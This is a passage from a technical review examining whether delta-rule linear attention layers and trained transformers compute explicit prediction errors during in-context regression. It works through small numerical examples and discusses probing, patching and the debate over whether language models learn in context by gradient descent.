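The layer looks up the value currently stored under the key $k_t$, which is $W_{t-1}k_t$, and moves it towards the new value $v_t$. The write strength $\beta_t$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the layer computes from the token. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) identifies $v_t$, $k_t$ and $\beta_t$ as the target, input and learning rate of the delta rule. Each token therefore produces one gradient step on the squared error for a single key-value pair. If the keys encode $x$ and the values encode $y$, the layer does in-context regression one example at a time. In a language model, the target is a vector that the layer computes from the token, not a label in the prompt.

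Unlike a single layer of plain linear attention starting from zero, a single delta-rule layer can subtract nonzero predictions while computing its output. It makes this correction from token to token instead of from layer to layer.

Multiplying out the bracket gives the second form of the update:

$$W_t = W_{t-1}\,(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top) + \beta_t v_t k_t^\top .$$

This has the same structure as the multiplied-out gradient step. A matrix made from the input shrinks the old model, and the label appears in a separate term.

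With a constant $\beta = 0.1$ and $W$ starting at 0, the key-value pair $(1, 1)$ brings $W$ to 0.1. For the next pair, $(2, 4)$, the first form looks up $0.1 \cdot 2 = 0.2$, gets an error of 3.8, and adds $0.1 \cdot 3.8 \cdot 2 = 0.76$ to $W$. The second form multiplies $W$ by $1 - 0.1 \cdot 4 = 0.6$ and adds $0.1 \cdot 4 \cdot 2 = 0.8$. Both forms give $W = 0.86$, but only the first computes the error of 3.8.

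A program would be unlikely to follow the second form literally for matrices of realistic size. With 128 coordinates each for keys and values, multiplying $W$ by the matrix in brackets takes about two million multiplications, while looking up $W k$ takes about 16,000. But a program that looks up the old value still doesn't have to compute the error. Schlag and colleagues also write the update as two terms, one that writes a blend of the old and new values and one that removes the old value. In the example, the blend is $0.1 \cdot 4 + 0.9 \cdot 0.2 = 0.58$, so the program would add $0.58 \cdot 2$ to $W$ and subtract $0.2 \cdot 2$. The result is again 0.86, without computing the error of 3.8.

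### Delta-rule layers in current models

Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, added a decay factor $\alpha_t$ between 0 and 1, so that the layer can clear its memory quickly:

$$W_t = \alpha_t W_{t-1}(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top) + \beta_t v_t k_t^\top = \alpha_t W_{t-1} + \beta_t\,(v_t - \alpha_t W_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^\top .$$

The decay changes the error. With $\alpha = 0.5$ for the second pair, the layer first reduces $W$ from 0.1 to 0.05, so the prediction is 0.1 and the error is 3.9. A researcher who searched the activations for $v_t - W_{t-1}k_t$ would look for 3.8 and miss the actual error.

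*DASC* (2026), a paper on compressing the memory of such models, lists several that use these layers. Qwen3-Next has Gated DeltaNet layers. Kimi-Linear and Kimi-K3 use Kimi Delta Attention, which has a separate decay factor for each coordinate of the key. Kimi-Linear has 20 such layers with 32 heads each, and Kimi-K3 has 69 with 96 heads each. Every head has its own $W$, so Kimi-K3 makes 6,624 of these updates per token.

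Descriptions of Kimi Delta Attention differ in whether they mention an error. According to *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), the layer retrieves the stored value, compares it with the new one and writes the difference. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) gives that difference its own symbol and calls it a residual. *Stuck on "A"* (2026) writes the update only in multiplied-out form, without a separate error term. These are choices of notation, so to find out whether the error exists as an activation, we have to look at the algorithm that runs.

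### What the training algorithm computes

Updating $W$ one token at a time is slow on graphics processors, which work best on large matrix products. *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) solved this for the ungated layer, now known as DeltaNet. Its algorithm divides the text into chunks, usually of 64 or 128 tokens, and processes each chunk's tokens together. The paper derives the algorithm from the multiplied-out form, so we might expect the error to disappear.

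Let $W_0$ be the state at the start of a chunk. For each token $i$ in the chunk, the algorithm computes two vectors that do not depend on $W_0$:

$$a_i = \beta_i\Big(v_i - \sum_{j<i} a_j\,(k_j \cdot k_i)\Big), \qquad h_i = \beta_i\Big(k_i - \sum_{j<i} h_j\,(k_j \cdot k_i)\Big).$$

It then computes $a_i - W_0 h_i$ for every token. Substituting the two definitions shows what this is:

$$a_i - W_0 h_i = \beta_i\Big[v_i - \Big(W_0 + \sum_{j<i}(a_j - W_0 h_j)\,k_j^\top\Big)k_i\Big] = \beta_i\,(v_i - W_{i-1}k_i).$$

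The round bracket is the state just before token $i$, so the result is the prediction error times the write strength. For the two pairs with $\beta = 0.1$ and a chunk that starts from $W_0 = 0.5$, the numbers are:

| Pair | State just before | $a_i$ | $h_i$ | $a_i - W_0 h_i$ | $\beta\,(v - Wk)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | $0.1 \times (1 - 0.5) = 0.05$ |
| (2, 4) | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.29 | $0.1 \times (4 - 1.1) = 0.29$ |

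The algorithm computes 0.29 without computing the state 0.55 or the prediction 1.1. It saves memory by avoiding the intermediate states. An error can therefore exist as an activation even if the prediction it refers to does not.

The rest of the algorithm depends on these scaled errors. Yang, Wang and colleagues' code for the forward pass stores the difference in its own variable and uses it to compute both the outputs within the chunk and the state passed to the next chunk. *Preconditioned DeltaNet* (2026) restates the same equations, and *Gated Delta Networks* extends the algorithm to layers with decay. *Kaczmarz Linear Attention* (2026) changes the gated version only by dividing the write strength by the squared length of the key.

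The scaled error is the error multiplied by $\beta_i$, the step size for that token. Because $\beta_i$ varies from token to token, the scaled error does not quite meet the strict definition of an explicit error, which requires the same factor for every token. The layer computes $\beta_i$ separately, so dividing the scaled error by $\beta_i$ would recover the exact error, but the chunk algorithm does not do this.

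### One function, several programs

Yang, Wang and colleagues also describe a fully parallel form that leaves the values unmodified. For a sequence that starts from $W = 0$, the outputs are the product of three matrices, $A\,T\,V$. $V$ contains the values, $A$ contains each query's dot products with the keys of the current and earlier tokens, and $T$ depends only on the keys and write strengths. The chunk algorithm multiplies $T$ by $V$ first, which gives the scaled errors, while the fully parallel form multiplies $A$ by $T$ first, which gives new attention scores for the original values.

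For the two pairs and a later query vector of 3, the row of $A$ is $(3, 6)$ and

$$T = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0 \\ -0.02 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad V = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Computing $TV$ first gives the scaled errors 0.1 and 0.38, and the output is $3 \cdot 0.1 + 6 \cdot 0.38 = 2.58$. Computing $AT$ first gives the scores 0.18 and 0.6, and the output is the same, $0.18 \cdot 1 + 0.6 \cdot 4 = 2.58$. The scaled errors therefore appear only if we compute $TV$ first.

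Yang, Wang and colleagues don't use the fully parallel form for training, because the computation needed for $T$ over the whole sequence grows with the cube of its length. They suggest that the scores from this form could be useful for interpretability research. A researcher who examined them would see attention to unmodified values and no errors, even though the model had trained with an algorithm that computed scaled errors at every step.

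Whether an explicit error appears can therefore depend on the implementation, because activations are intermediate values, and two programs for the same function can compute different ones. This was also true of the single attention layer, where a designer could move the subtraction from the value matrix to the output matrix.

One objection is that an error that depends on the implementation is too fragile to be interesting. The layers in *Stuck on "A"* train with a chunk algorithm and generate text by updating a state token by token. It seems odd that a model with fixed weights could gain or lose an error because an engineer replaced one piece of code with an equivalent one.

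Interventions give a partial answer. All the programs for a delta-rule layer start from the same keys, values and write strengths, and changing one of these has the same effect in each program. In the example, adding 1 to the second value raises the output by $0.1 \cdot 2 \cdot 3 = 0.6$ with either placement of the brackets. Adding 1 to the error has the same effect, because the error is the value minus the prediction. The programs are therefore different ways to implement one mechanism. The label-entry network and the error-free network also start from the same inputs and labels, but they are two different mechanisms, because changing a label entry between their layers has an effect of 0.3 in one and 0.15 in the other.

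In every program that implements a delta-rule layer, each token thus changes the state by $\beta_t$ times the prediction error times the key, after any decay. Whether the error is also an activation depends on the code. The architecture of Kimi-K3 guarantees 6,624 error-correcting updates for each token, but the program running the model may never compute $v_t - W k_t$ as a separate vector.

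## What trained regression networks contain

Hand-built networks can store the errors in the label entry, in a scratch entry, or in the attention scores, or not store them at all, and still make the same predictions. Studies of trained networks vary in how strong their evidence is about which of these designs training produces. Matching outputs show only what function a network computes. Comparing weight matrices reveals more, because the matrices and the prompt together determine every activation. A successful probe shows that a quantity can be recovered from the activations, and an intervention shows whether the output depends on it. Most published work compares outputs or matrices.

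### Outputs

Akyürek and colleagues trained ordinary softmax transformers with up to 16 layers on noise-free problems with eight input coordinates. The textbook method that best described the predictions changed with depth. One-layer networks came closest to a single gradient step, though not very close. Networks with two to four layers came closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more matched ordinary least squares, which finds the best-fitting linear model directly. When the labels were noisy, the predictions followed ridge regression with the best amount of shrinkage for the noise level.

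These results don't show whether the errors exist inside the network, because a closed formula and repeated error correction both give the least-squares answer. On noise-free labels, the least-squares model also fits every example exactly, so all its errors are zero. Any nonzero errors in the network would be those of an intermediate model, which can't be identified from the final predictions.

### The matrices of deep linear networks

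Von Oswald and colleagues began their multi-layer experiments with a looped network, which applies the same linear-attention layer twice. Early in training, the network behaved like plain gradient descent. By the end, it outperformed two steps of gradient descent and matched GD++, a variant that also transforms the inputs, on tasks both within the training range and outside it.

The trained matrices support the view that these networks implement GD++. Averaging them with the GD++ matrices gave a network that behaved like both. In a looped network with three passes, the trained matrices looked the same as the constructed ones after a correction for scale. The strength of the input transformation, $\gamma$, can also be read directly from the trained matrices. It was 0.179, 0.099, 0.056 and 0.029 for prompts with 10, 25, 50 and 100 examples, respectively.

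These matrices imply that the network computes an explicit error, although the paper doesn't report measuring one. The attention scores ignore the label entries, so those entries contain the errors after the first pass. The second pass uses the same value matrix, so it reads these errors. But looping leaves few alternatives, since a network that uses the labels in the first pass has to use whatever replaces them in the second. The result is therefore good evidence that this network uses errors, but weaker evidence that training favours such a design.

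The match would also have to be very close for the label entries to be exact. In the two-pair example with labels 1 and 4, suppose a small part of the label leaks into the score, making it $x_i(x_j + 0.02\,\ell_j)$ instead of $x_i x_j$. After the first layer, the label entries are 0.082 and 2.128 instead of 0.1 and 2.2. The first entry is 18% too small, but a leak of this size would be hard to see in a picture of the matrices.

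### Five separate layers

Von Oswald and colleagues then trained a network with five layers that did not share matrices. To match it, they had to give GD++ a separate step size and $\gamma$ for each layer, ten parameters in all. The predictions then agreed almost perfectly, and the loss was close to zero.

The comparison of matrices mostly failed for the network in which training could choose a different role for each layer, so this network's matrices are the least informative. Averaging the trained and constructed matrices raised the loss, except for some random seeds. Von Oswald and colleagues explain that the scale of one layer affects the scale required in other layers, so correcting each layer separately is not enough. They left a better correction to future work.

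Agreement with GD++ also does not show whether a trained network uses explicit error terms, because some versions of GD++ never use errors from a nonzero prediction. For example, a two-layer version could receive a prompt whose sums of squared inputs are 5 in one direction and 1 in the other. If the first layer has a step size of zero and $\gamma = 0.1214$, it leaves the labels unchanged and brings both sums to about 0.77. One gradient step of the right size then gives the exact least-squares answer. The second layer takes this step using the original labels, which are errors only for a model that predicts zero. A fixed $\gamma$ cannot equalise the sums in every prompt, but several layers could come close.

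If the step sizes in the early layers are clearly above zero, the later layers receive labels from which the network has already subtracted something. A researcher could check the step sizes from the ten fitted parameters, provided the trained matrices have the same structure as GD++.

### Closer to a standard transformer

The results were similar for a looped network with ten passes and for a 12-layer network with feed-forward layers and four attention heads per layer. Based on the second result, Von Oswald and colleagues hypothesize that such networks approximate GD++. Feed-forward layers can change a label entry according to its content, so the entry may no longer hold the error even if the predictions are similar.

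Clipping can also change the label entries. In networks with more than two layers, the researchers clipped all token values to between −10 and 10 to stabilise training. This rarely affects labels in the training range, whose standard deviation is about 1.8. But in tests with much larger inputs or labels, an entry could reach the limit and no longer equal the error.

Von Oswald and colleagues also tested LayerNorm, a standard component that subtracts the average of a token's entries and divides by their standard deviation. When they placed it between two linear layers, the predictions became worse than those of two gradient steps, though they still resembled GD++. They suspect that the averaging destroys information about inputs and labels.

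The two-pair example is an extreme case of this. After the first layer, the tokens are $(1, 0.1)$ and $(2, 2.2)$. LayerNorm turns them into $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1)$, so the second layer receives −1 and 1 instead of the errors 0.1 and 2.2. With more entries per token, less information is lost, but the scaling factor still varies from token to token. The residual stream may therefore contain an explicit error that the next layer receives only in distorted form.

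### Training with the label row kept separate

Ahn and colleagues trained three linear attention layers in which the value matrix could only copy the label entry and the scores could depend only on the inputs. Training could choose only the preconditioner $A_k$ in each layer. Each prompt had 20 examples with five-dimensional inputs, whose variances along different directions ranged from 0.0625 to 1. In five runs, each with a different orientation of these directions, all three preconditioners approached multiples of $\Sigma^{-1}$, the inverse of the input covariance. The networks had therefore not learned plain gradient descent, which would require multiples of the identity.

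We can infer from the loss in this experiment that the network uses the errors. The hidden weights had covariance $\Sigma^{-1}$, so the labels had a variance of 5. According to the theory for one layer, the best single step would leave an average squared error of $5 \times (1 - 1/1.3)$, or about 1.15. The trained network's loss was almost zero, so the later layers must have contributed. Under the constraint, those layers can use only the label entries, which hold the exact errors.

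In a second experiment with ten examples, Ahn and colleagues also let the layers transform the inputs. The transformation matrices approached multiples of the identity, which makes the method a preconditioned form of GD++. The preconditioners grew from the first layer to the third, so the network took small steps first and larger ones later. Ahn and colleagues point out that large steps are safer once the earlier layers have evened out the inputs.

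Cheng and colleagues repeated both experiments with softmax, ReLU and exponential attention, using prompts of 30 examples and labels from several families of nonlinear functions. They measured how far each trained matrix was from its predicted form, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match. Most distances kept falling during training, but a few levelled off at around 0.2. The researchers could not tell whether training had stalled or reached another solution.

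This uncertainty about the network's steps doesn't affect whether the errors are present. The scores depend only on inputs, so the label entries hold the exact errors for any query and key matrices.

The table summarises what the trained matrices imply.

| Trained network | What training could choose | Do the label entries hold the errors? | Do later layers use nonzero errors? |
|---|---|---|---|
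| Looped linear layers (von Oswald and colleagues) | All matrices, the same in every pass | Yes, as far as the matrices match GD++ | Yes, because every pass has the same value matrix |
| Five separate linear layers (von Oswald and colleagues) | All matrices | Likely, but the comparison of matrices mostly failed | Depends on the early step sizes |
| Three linear layers (Ahn and colleagues) | Preconditioners and, in one experiment, input transformations | Yes, even before training | Yes, because one step could not reach the low loss |
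| Three nonlinear layers (Cheng and colleagues) | Query and key matrices, step sizes and, in one experiment, input transformations | Yes, even before training | Yes, if the trained steps are not zero |

Ahn et al. and Cheng et al. therefore have the clearest cases of explicit errors, but the errors are present because of the constraints they imposed on their networks. Their experiments show that training makes good use of errors that are already available, not that an unconstrained network would create them.

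### When inputs and labels arrive separately

All these networks receive each input and its label in one token. Von Oswald and colleagues also tested prompts in which inputs and labels alternate as separate tokens, as they would in ordinary text. They proved that one attention layer can combine each input with its label. In their construction, each token includes a code for its position. The layer uses these codes to find the next token, then replaces the current token's code with a copy of the next token's content. The token for $x_1$ then contains the pair $(x_1, y_1)$.

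The researchers then trained a two-layer network on prompts that put each input and its label in separate tokens. Training failed with linear layers alone, so the first layer needed a softmax. They measured how much the first layer's output at each token changed when they changed the other tokens. Shortly before the loss dropped, the output became highly sensitive to the next token but not to the others. They take this as evidence that the first layer copies each label into the token that holds its input.

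The network produces the copied label entry, and the entry's position can depend on the learned matrices. A researcher looking for the error must first locate the copied label.

The original label may also remain in its own token, where a later layer could use it instead of the error. In the usual format, by contrast, a layer that changes the label entry overwrites the only copy of the label. The leftover tokens can also cause problems, because the copying layer pairs each label with the next input. In a prompt with the pairs $(1, 1)$ and $(2, 4)$, the token for the first label would acquire the second input, 2. Von Oswald and colleagues suggest that a second attention head could set these tokens to zero, which would again leave only one copy of each label.

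The trained two-layer network doesn't need to compute the errors of a nonzero model. Its loss matched that of one gradient step, not two, because the first layer did the copying and only the second did any regression. That step starts from a model with zero weights, so the errors are just the labels. A network with this layout would need at least three layers to use the errors of a nonzero model.

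In a causal transformer, a token cannot attend to the next one, so the label's token must collect the input from the token before it, rather than the input's token collecting the label.

The gated recurrent networks that learn one gradient step give similarly limited evidence of explicit error terms, since that step needs no subtraction either. These networks can learn compressed versions of the hand-built solution, so their individual units need not correspond to the entries of any construction.

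### What probes have recovered

Akyürek and colleagues probed trained transformers for the moment vector (the sum of each input times its label) and the least-squares weight vector, using noise-free problems with four input coordinates. They trained a separate probe for each number of examples. Each probe learned which tokens to read, then estimated the quantity from them with either a linear map or a small neural network.

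The probes could recover the moment vector from about layer 7 and the weight vector from about layer 12. They did badly on the input layer, so the network must have done some of the computation itself. As a control, the researchers trained a transformer on a task whose weights were always the same, so it had nothing to learn from the prompt. Probes on this network were much worse at recovering the moment vector.

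The probes mostly read from the token of the latest label. Once there were more than four examples, they read about equally from all the later labels. We would expect this if each label token contains an estimate based on the prompt so far, because four noise-free examples normally determine the weights and later ones don't change them.

Several algorithms would compute the two quantities in this order. Gradient descent starting from zero first computes a multiple of the moment vector, and the closed-form solution multiplies the same vector by an inverse matrix. Neither quantity is an error, and a network could compute the second from the first with or without subtracting predictions from labels.

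Small neural networks recovered both quantities better than linear probes did. Akyürek and colleagues conclude that the transformer, unlike their hand-built version, encodes them nonlinearly. Nonlinear encoding would seriously complicate probing for the prediction error. A nonlinear probe that receives the label, the input and the weight vector could compute the error itself, by multiplying the last two and subtracting the result from the label, even if the transformer had never computed it.

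*Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023), a follow-up that shares several authors with von Oswald and colleagues' paper, studies networks trained to predict the next element of a sequence. Its probes decode the upcoming element and a preconditioned input, which is the current input multiplied by an approximate inverse matrix. The preconditioned input contains no current label and resembles the entries $u$ of the error-free network, which also transforms the query input before combining it with the labels.

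None of these probes targets the error on individual examples. No other published study, including work from 2025 and 2026, appears to have probed a trained regression transformer for this error, although such a result could be in an appendix under another name.

### The second-order account

Fu and colleagues dispute that trained transformers use gradient descent at all. They trained a softmax transformer with the GPT-2 architecture and a causal mask on noise-free regression. They then fitted a new linear read-out to each layer and compared its predictions with successive steps of known algorithms.

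Each middle layer of the transformer made about as much progress as three iterations of Newton's method, and some matched hundreds of gradient descent steps. Gradient descent would need exponentially more steps to match each successive layer. The transformer also performed well on inputs that vary much more in some directions than in others, which slow down gradient descent but hardly affect Newton's method.

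One of their two measures is called the "similarity of errors", but these errors are not activations. The researchers calculate them outside the network by subtracting the true labels from its predictions. Two algorithms get a high score if they make similar mistakes, whether or not either of them represents a mistake internally. (The other measure compares the linear models implied by the predictions.)

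If the transformer actually runs Newton's method, it does not need to compute prediction errors, because the labels enter the calculation only at the end, when it multiplies the estimated inverse by the moment vector. This would also fit the probing results, in which the moment vector appears before the weight vector.

But fast progress is also possible with errors in the label entries. Fu and colleagues mention later work by Vladymyrov and colleagues (2024), who found that a variant of gradient descent can imitate Newton's method. A short calculation with GD++ shows how. Suppose that the first gradient step removes 10% of the error in some direction. Let the step size double in every layer, and let $\gamma$ be a quarter of $\eta/N$ in each. If $a$ is the share of the remaining error that one layer removes, the next layer removes

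$$2a\,\Big(1 - \frac{a}{4}\Big)^2 .$$

The table shows how much of the original error remains. For Newton's method, the first estimate leaves 90%, and each iteration squares the remaining share.

| Layers or iterations | Gradient descent | GD++ with doubling steps | Newton's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
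| 5 | 0.59 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Plain gradient descent would need 33 steps to match five of these GD++ layers. The same settings also work in directions where the first step removes more of the error, up to all of it. The label entries of the GD++ network contain the exact errors at every layer, while Newton's method has none. We therefore cannot tell from the speed of convergence whether a network uses errors. The growing steps in Ahn and colleagues' second experiment are at least consistent with this version of GD++.

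Neither Newton's method nor GD++ fully explains the trained transformer. Fu and colleagues' construction performs one Newton iteration per layer, and a GD++ layer is about as fast, but each trained middle layer made three times as much progress. The trained layers have several heads and feed-forward parts, so they may combine steps in a way that neither construction describes.

### Testing whether a network uses the error

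Even a successful probe for the error would not show that the network uses the error. Suppose a network writes out the answer to a division problem digit by digit, and a probe can read the quotient almost perfectly from its activations. A researcher then patches the route to the answer with activations from another problem. If this changes the output when the two problems are at different digit positions, but not when only their quotients differ, the route carries the digit position and not the quotient.

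A study of regression could use the same design. It would take activations from prompts that share either the label or the error with the original prompt, but not both. In the two-pair example, the labels are 1 and 4, and the first example has an error of 0.1 after one layer. Two other prompts with the same inputs provide the replacements:

- With labels 2 and 8.5, the first example has a different label but the same error, $2 - 1.9 = 0.1$.
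- With labels 1 and 9, it has the same label but a different error, $1 - 1.9 = -0.9$.

The researcher replaces the first example's whole token between the two layers, so there is no need to know which entry matters. For the query input 3, the label-entry network and the error-free network respond in opposite ways:

| Replacement token | Label-entry network | Error-free network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.05 | 4.05 |
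| Different label, same error | 4.05 | 4.20 |
| Same label, different error | 3.75 | 4.05 |

A network that computes errors in its attention scores, as Bai and colleagues' construction does, would look more like the error-free network, because its example tokens keep the original labels. But the first replacement would raise its prediction by 0.3 instead of 0.15, so the size of the effect matters as well as its presence. For the same reason, the earlier tests, which change a label entry or stop the example tokens from updating, would still be useful.

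Tests for explicit error terms in a trained network should use labels that contain noise or more structure than a linear model can fit. Otherwise the errors vanish as the predictions improve. The examples should also vary enough that the errors are not a multiple of the labels, or a probe for one would recover the other.

The researcher must then decide which model's errors to look for. The model at each layer of a hand-built network is known, but in a trained network it has to be inferred from the predictions. Fu and colleagues keep the examples fixed, change the query many times, and fit a linear model to the answers. Using this method with a new read-out for each layer would give an estimate of the intermediate model, and so of its errors on the examples. However, the read-out is itself a probe and may extract an answer that the network does not use at that layer.

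Causal transformers could also compute a different error term. Akyürek et al. and Fu et al. both train the network to predict every label in the prompt, so it makes a prediction at the token for $x_i$ before it receives $y_i$. The next token contains $y_i$ and can attend to the previous one, so the network could subtract the prediction from the label there. The result would be the error of a model fitted only to the earlier examples, which a probe for the final model's error could miss.

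For either candidate, a linear probe is the safer choice, and it should do better than a linear probe fitted to the same network before training. The slope between the probed activation and the error should be the same in every prompt, since an explicit error allows only a fixed scale. Five separate linear layers would be a good place to start, because the label entry is known there and examining the matrices has not yet settled the question.

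## Whether the result carries over to language models

The networks in the regression studies were trained only on regression, and the researchers chose which input coordinates held the labels. A language model is trained to predict text, and its prompts contain words instead of numbers in known coordinates. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, nevertheless argue that in-context learning in language models is a form of gradient descent, with the value vectors serving as error signals. If the value vectors do serve this role, every attention layer of a language model contains explicit errors.

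### Attention written as a weight update

The argument starts with an ordinary linear layer that learns by gradient descent. The layer has a starting matrix $W_0$ and receives training inputs $x_i$. Back-propagation, the standard way to compute gradients in a network, gives an error signal $e_i$ for each input, which is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, times minus the learning rate. Training adds $\sum_i e_i x_i^\top$ to the weights, so the output for a new input $x$ is

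$$\Big(W_0 + \sum_i e_i x_i^\top\Big)x = W_0\,x + \sum_i e_i\,(x_i \cdot x).$$

The last sum has the form of linear attention, with the error signals as value vectors and the training inputs as keys. Dai and colleagues credit this identity to earlier work and then apply it in reverse. Their prompts contain labelled examples followed by the query text. Without the softmax and the usual scaling, the output of an attention head for a query vector $q$ is

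$$W_{\text{query}}\,q + \sum_i v_i\,(k_i \cdot q) = \Big(W_{\text{query}} + \sum_i v_i k_i^\top\Big)q ,$$

where the sum runs over the example tokens, and $W_{\text{query}}$ is the same kind of sum over the tokens of the query text. Dai and colleagues treat $W_{\text{query}}$ as the starting weights and the other sum as their update. "By analogy" with $e_i$, they call the value vectors meta-gradients.

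### The algebra fits any value vectors

The second equation only moves a bracket, as Schlag and colleagues did when they combined values and keys into one matrix. It involves no target or prediction, so it holds for any value vectors.

For example, take the keys 1 and 2, the arbitrary values 7 and −3, and the query 3. Attention gives $7 \cdot 3 - 3 \cdot 6 = 3$. The "weight update" is $7 \cdot 1 - 3 \cdot 2 = 1$, and multiplying it by the query gives 3 again.

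We can invent a regression problem in which these arbitrary values are exactly the prediction errors. A starting model of $w = 0.9$ predicts 0.9 and 1.8 for the two keys, so targets of 7.9 and −1.2 give errors of 7 and −3. But this match was guaranteed, because we calculated the targets from the values. In the regression experiments, the labels in the prompt fix the targets in advance, so the values could have failed to match the errors.

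If the targets are fixed in advance, there is a reason to doubt that the value vectors are the errors of $W_{\text{query}}$, the model they supposedly update. In a causal language model, the examples come before the query text, so their value vectors cannot depend on it. $W_{\text{query}}$ does depend on the query text, so changing that text changes what $W_{\text{query}}$ predicts for the examples. The targets and value vectors stay the same, so the value vectors cannot be the errors of $W_{\text{query}}$ for every query.

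They could still be the errors of another model, such as one that earlier layers have fitted to the examples, as in the label-entry networks. The algebra allows this but is not evidence for it.

### Comparing in-context learning with fine-tuning

Dai and colleagues also compared behaviour, using two GPT models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters on six text classification datasets. Each model either received up to 32 examples in its prompt or underwent fine-tuning, which means further training, on the same examples. The fine-tuning changed only the key and value matrices and took one step per example, in the order of the prompt. The results below give the smaller model first:

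- In-context learning correctly answered 85.6% and 89.4% of the questions that only fine-tuning had enabled the model to answer.
- The two methods changed the attention outputs in somewhat similar directions. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.186 and 0.225.
- The attention scores within the query text had a similarity of 0.442 and 0.434 to those of the fine-tuned model, compared with 0.338 and 0.355 to those of the original model.

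The first result needs a better baseline. On SST2, a dataset of film reviews, the smaller model answered 92.7% of all questions correctly in context, and its overlap with fine-tuning was 91.8%. We would expect about that much overlap even if the two methods were unrelated. The overlap is more informative on CB, where it was 87.5% while accuracy was only 57.1%, but CB has just 56 validation questions.

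As further evidence, Dai and colleagues added an average of earlier value vectors to the attention output. This imitates momentum, which averages recent gradients and often improves gradient descent. Average accuracy on six in-context tasks rose from 51.9% to 54.7%. Dai and colleagues note that the change makes attention favour recent tokens, which was already known to help language models. The change could therefore improve accuracy even if the value vectors are not gradients.

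These tests check whether in-context learning resembles fine-tuning, a claim that also turned out to be fragile. None of them compares a value vector with a prediction error, so they don't test whether language models compute explicit error terms.

### Untrained models score about as well

*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with the smaller model and found a flaw in the measure for attention outputs. Dai and colleagues had scaled every output to length 1 before calculating how much it changed. With this scaling, two unrelated random changes can have a similarity of 0.25, more than either model achieved. Without it, the average similarity in the repeated experiment fell from 0.187 to 0.102. For the attention scores, Deutch and colleagues compared the two methods' changes instead of the scores themselves, which mostly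 reflect what the model did before it received any examples.

They then applied the corrected measures to two models that cannot learn in context. One had entirely random weights, and the other had random weights except in its trained embeddings (the vectors that represent words and positions) and normalisation layers.

| Measure | Model | SST2 | SST5 | MR | Subj | CB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
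| Change in attention outputs | Trained | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| | Trained embeddings only | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| | Untrained | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Change in attention scores | Trained | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| | Trained embeddings only | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| | Untrained | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.26 |

For attention outputs, the trained model beats both baselines only on CB, so most of this similarity cannot come from a learning algorithm it acquired in training. The result for attention scores is less clear, because the trained model leads on SST2, SST5 and Subj. Deutch and colleagues also note that their measures assume one particular match in every layer, so a looser correspondence is still possible.

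### Errors that come from later layers

Deutch and colleagues raise a second objection, which directly concerns the value vectors. Back-propagation starts from the loss at the model's final output and works backwards, so the error signal for a layer depends on all the layers above it. In a forward pass, a layer can use only what the layers below it have computed. Deutch and colleagues call this constraint layer causality.

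In a 24-layer model, layer 10 computes its value vectors before layers 11 to 24 have run. It cannot compute them from the error signal that fine-tuning would send back through those later layers, although earlier layers could in principle approximate that signal. The small regression models inside the hand-built networks avoid this problem because their errors require only a label from the prompt and a prediction that earlier layers have already made.

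Deutch and colleagues therefore tested a version of fine-tuning that respects the constraint. It uses the model's final read-out to predict the next word from each layer's output, then updates that layer using only the error of that prediction. Averaged over six datasets, the similarity to in-context learning rose from 0.102 to 0.167 for changes in attention outputs and from 0.267 to 0.336 for changes in attention scores. Both similarities are still low, and both fell on AGNews, a dataset of news articles. The new method also makes larger updates, which the researchers could not rule out as the cause of the improvement.

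### Weights and the order of examples

In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) distinguish the claim that some transformer weights perform gradient descent from the claim that training on ordinary text produces such weights. The constructions prove only the first claim, and experiments on networks trained solely on regression prompts don't establish the second.

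Some of their evidence against the second claim comes from the weights of LLaMa-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters. At this size, the key and query matrices in von Oswald and colleagues' construction would be more than 99.99% zeros, but LLaMa-7B's matrices have far fewer values near zero. This evidence is weak because a rotated version of the constructed network would behave identically and have few zeros.

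Order is a more serious problem for gradient descent. A gradient step on all the examples at once gives the same result in any order, but language models are sensitive to the order of the examples in their prompts. Shen and colleagues put eight AGNews examples in ten different orders and measured how much the output probabilities varied. They varied more with in-context learning than with fine-tuning, even when fine-tuning processed the examples one at a time. Deutch and colleagues reply that the mismatch with full-batch gradient descent is easy to remove by taking the steps in sequence, as Dai and colleagues did. Sequential steps would make the order matter, but they don't explain why it matters so much more for in-context learning.

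A network can depend on the order of its examples and still contain exact errors, so neither side's point settles whether errors exist. In the causal label-entry network, the pairs $(1, 1)$ and $(2, 4)$ gave a prediction of 4.29 for the query input 3 after two layers. Swapping the pairs changes the prediction to 4.17, but each label entry still holds the error of the model at that entry's position.

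Shen and colleagues also fine-tuned LLaMa-7B on one to eight examples from each of four datasets, for 200 passes. They trained either the whole model or only the value matrix of a single layer, and compared the ten most likely next words with those from in-context learning. The fine-tuned and in-context lists overlapped less than the lists from two in-context runs with the examples in different orders. But most pairs of fine-tuned models from different stages of training also had little overlap, so a small overlap doesn't imply a different kind of algorithm.

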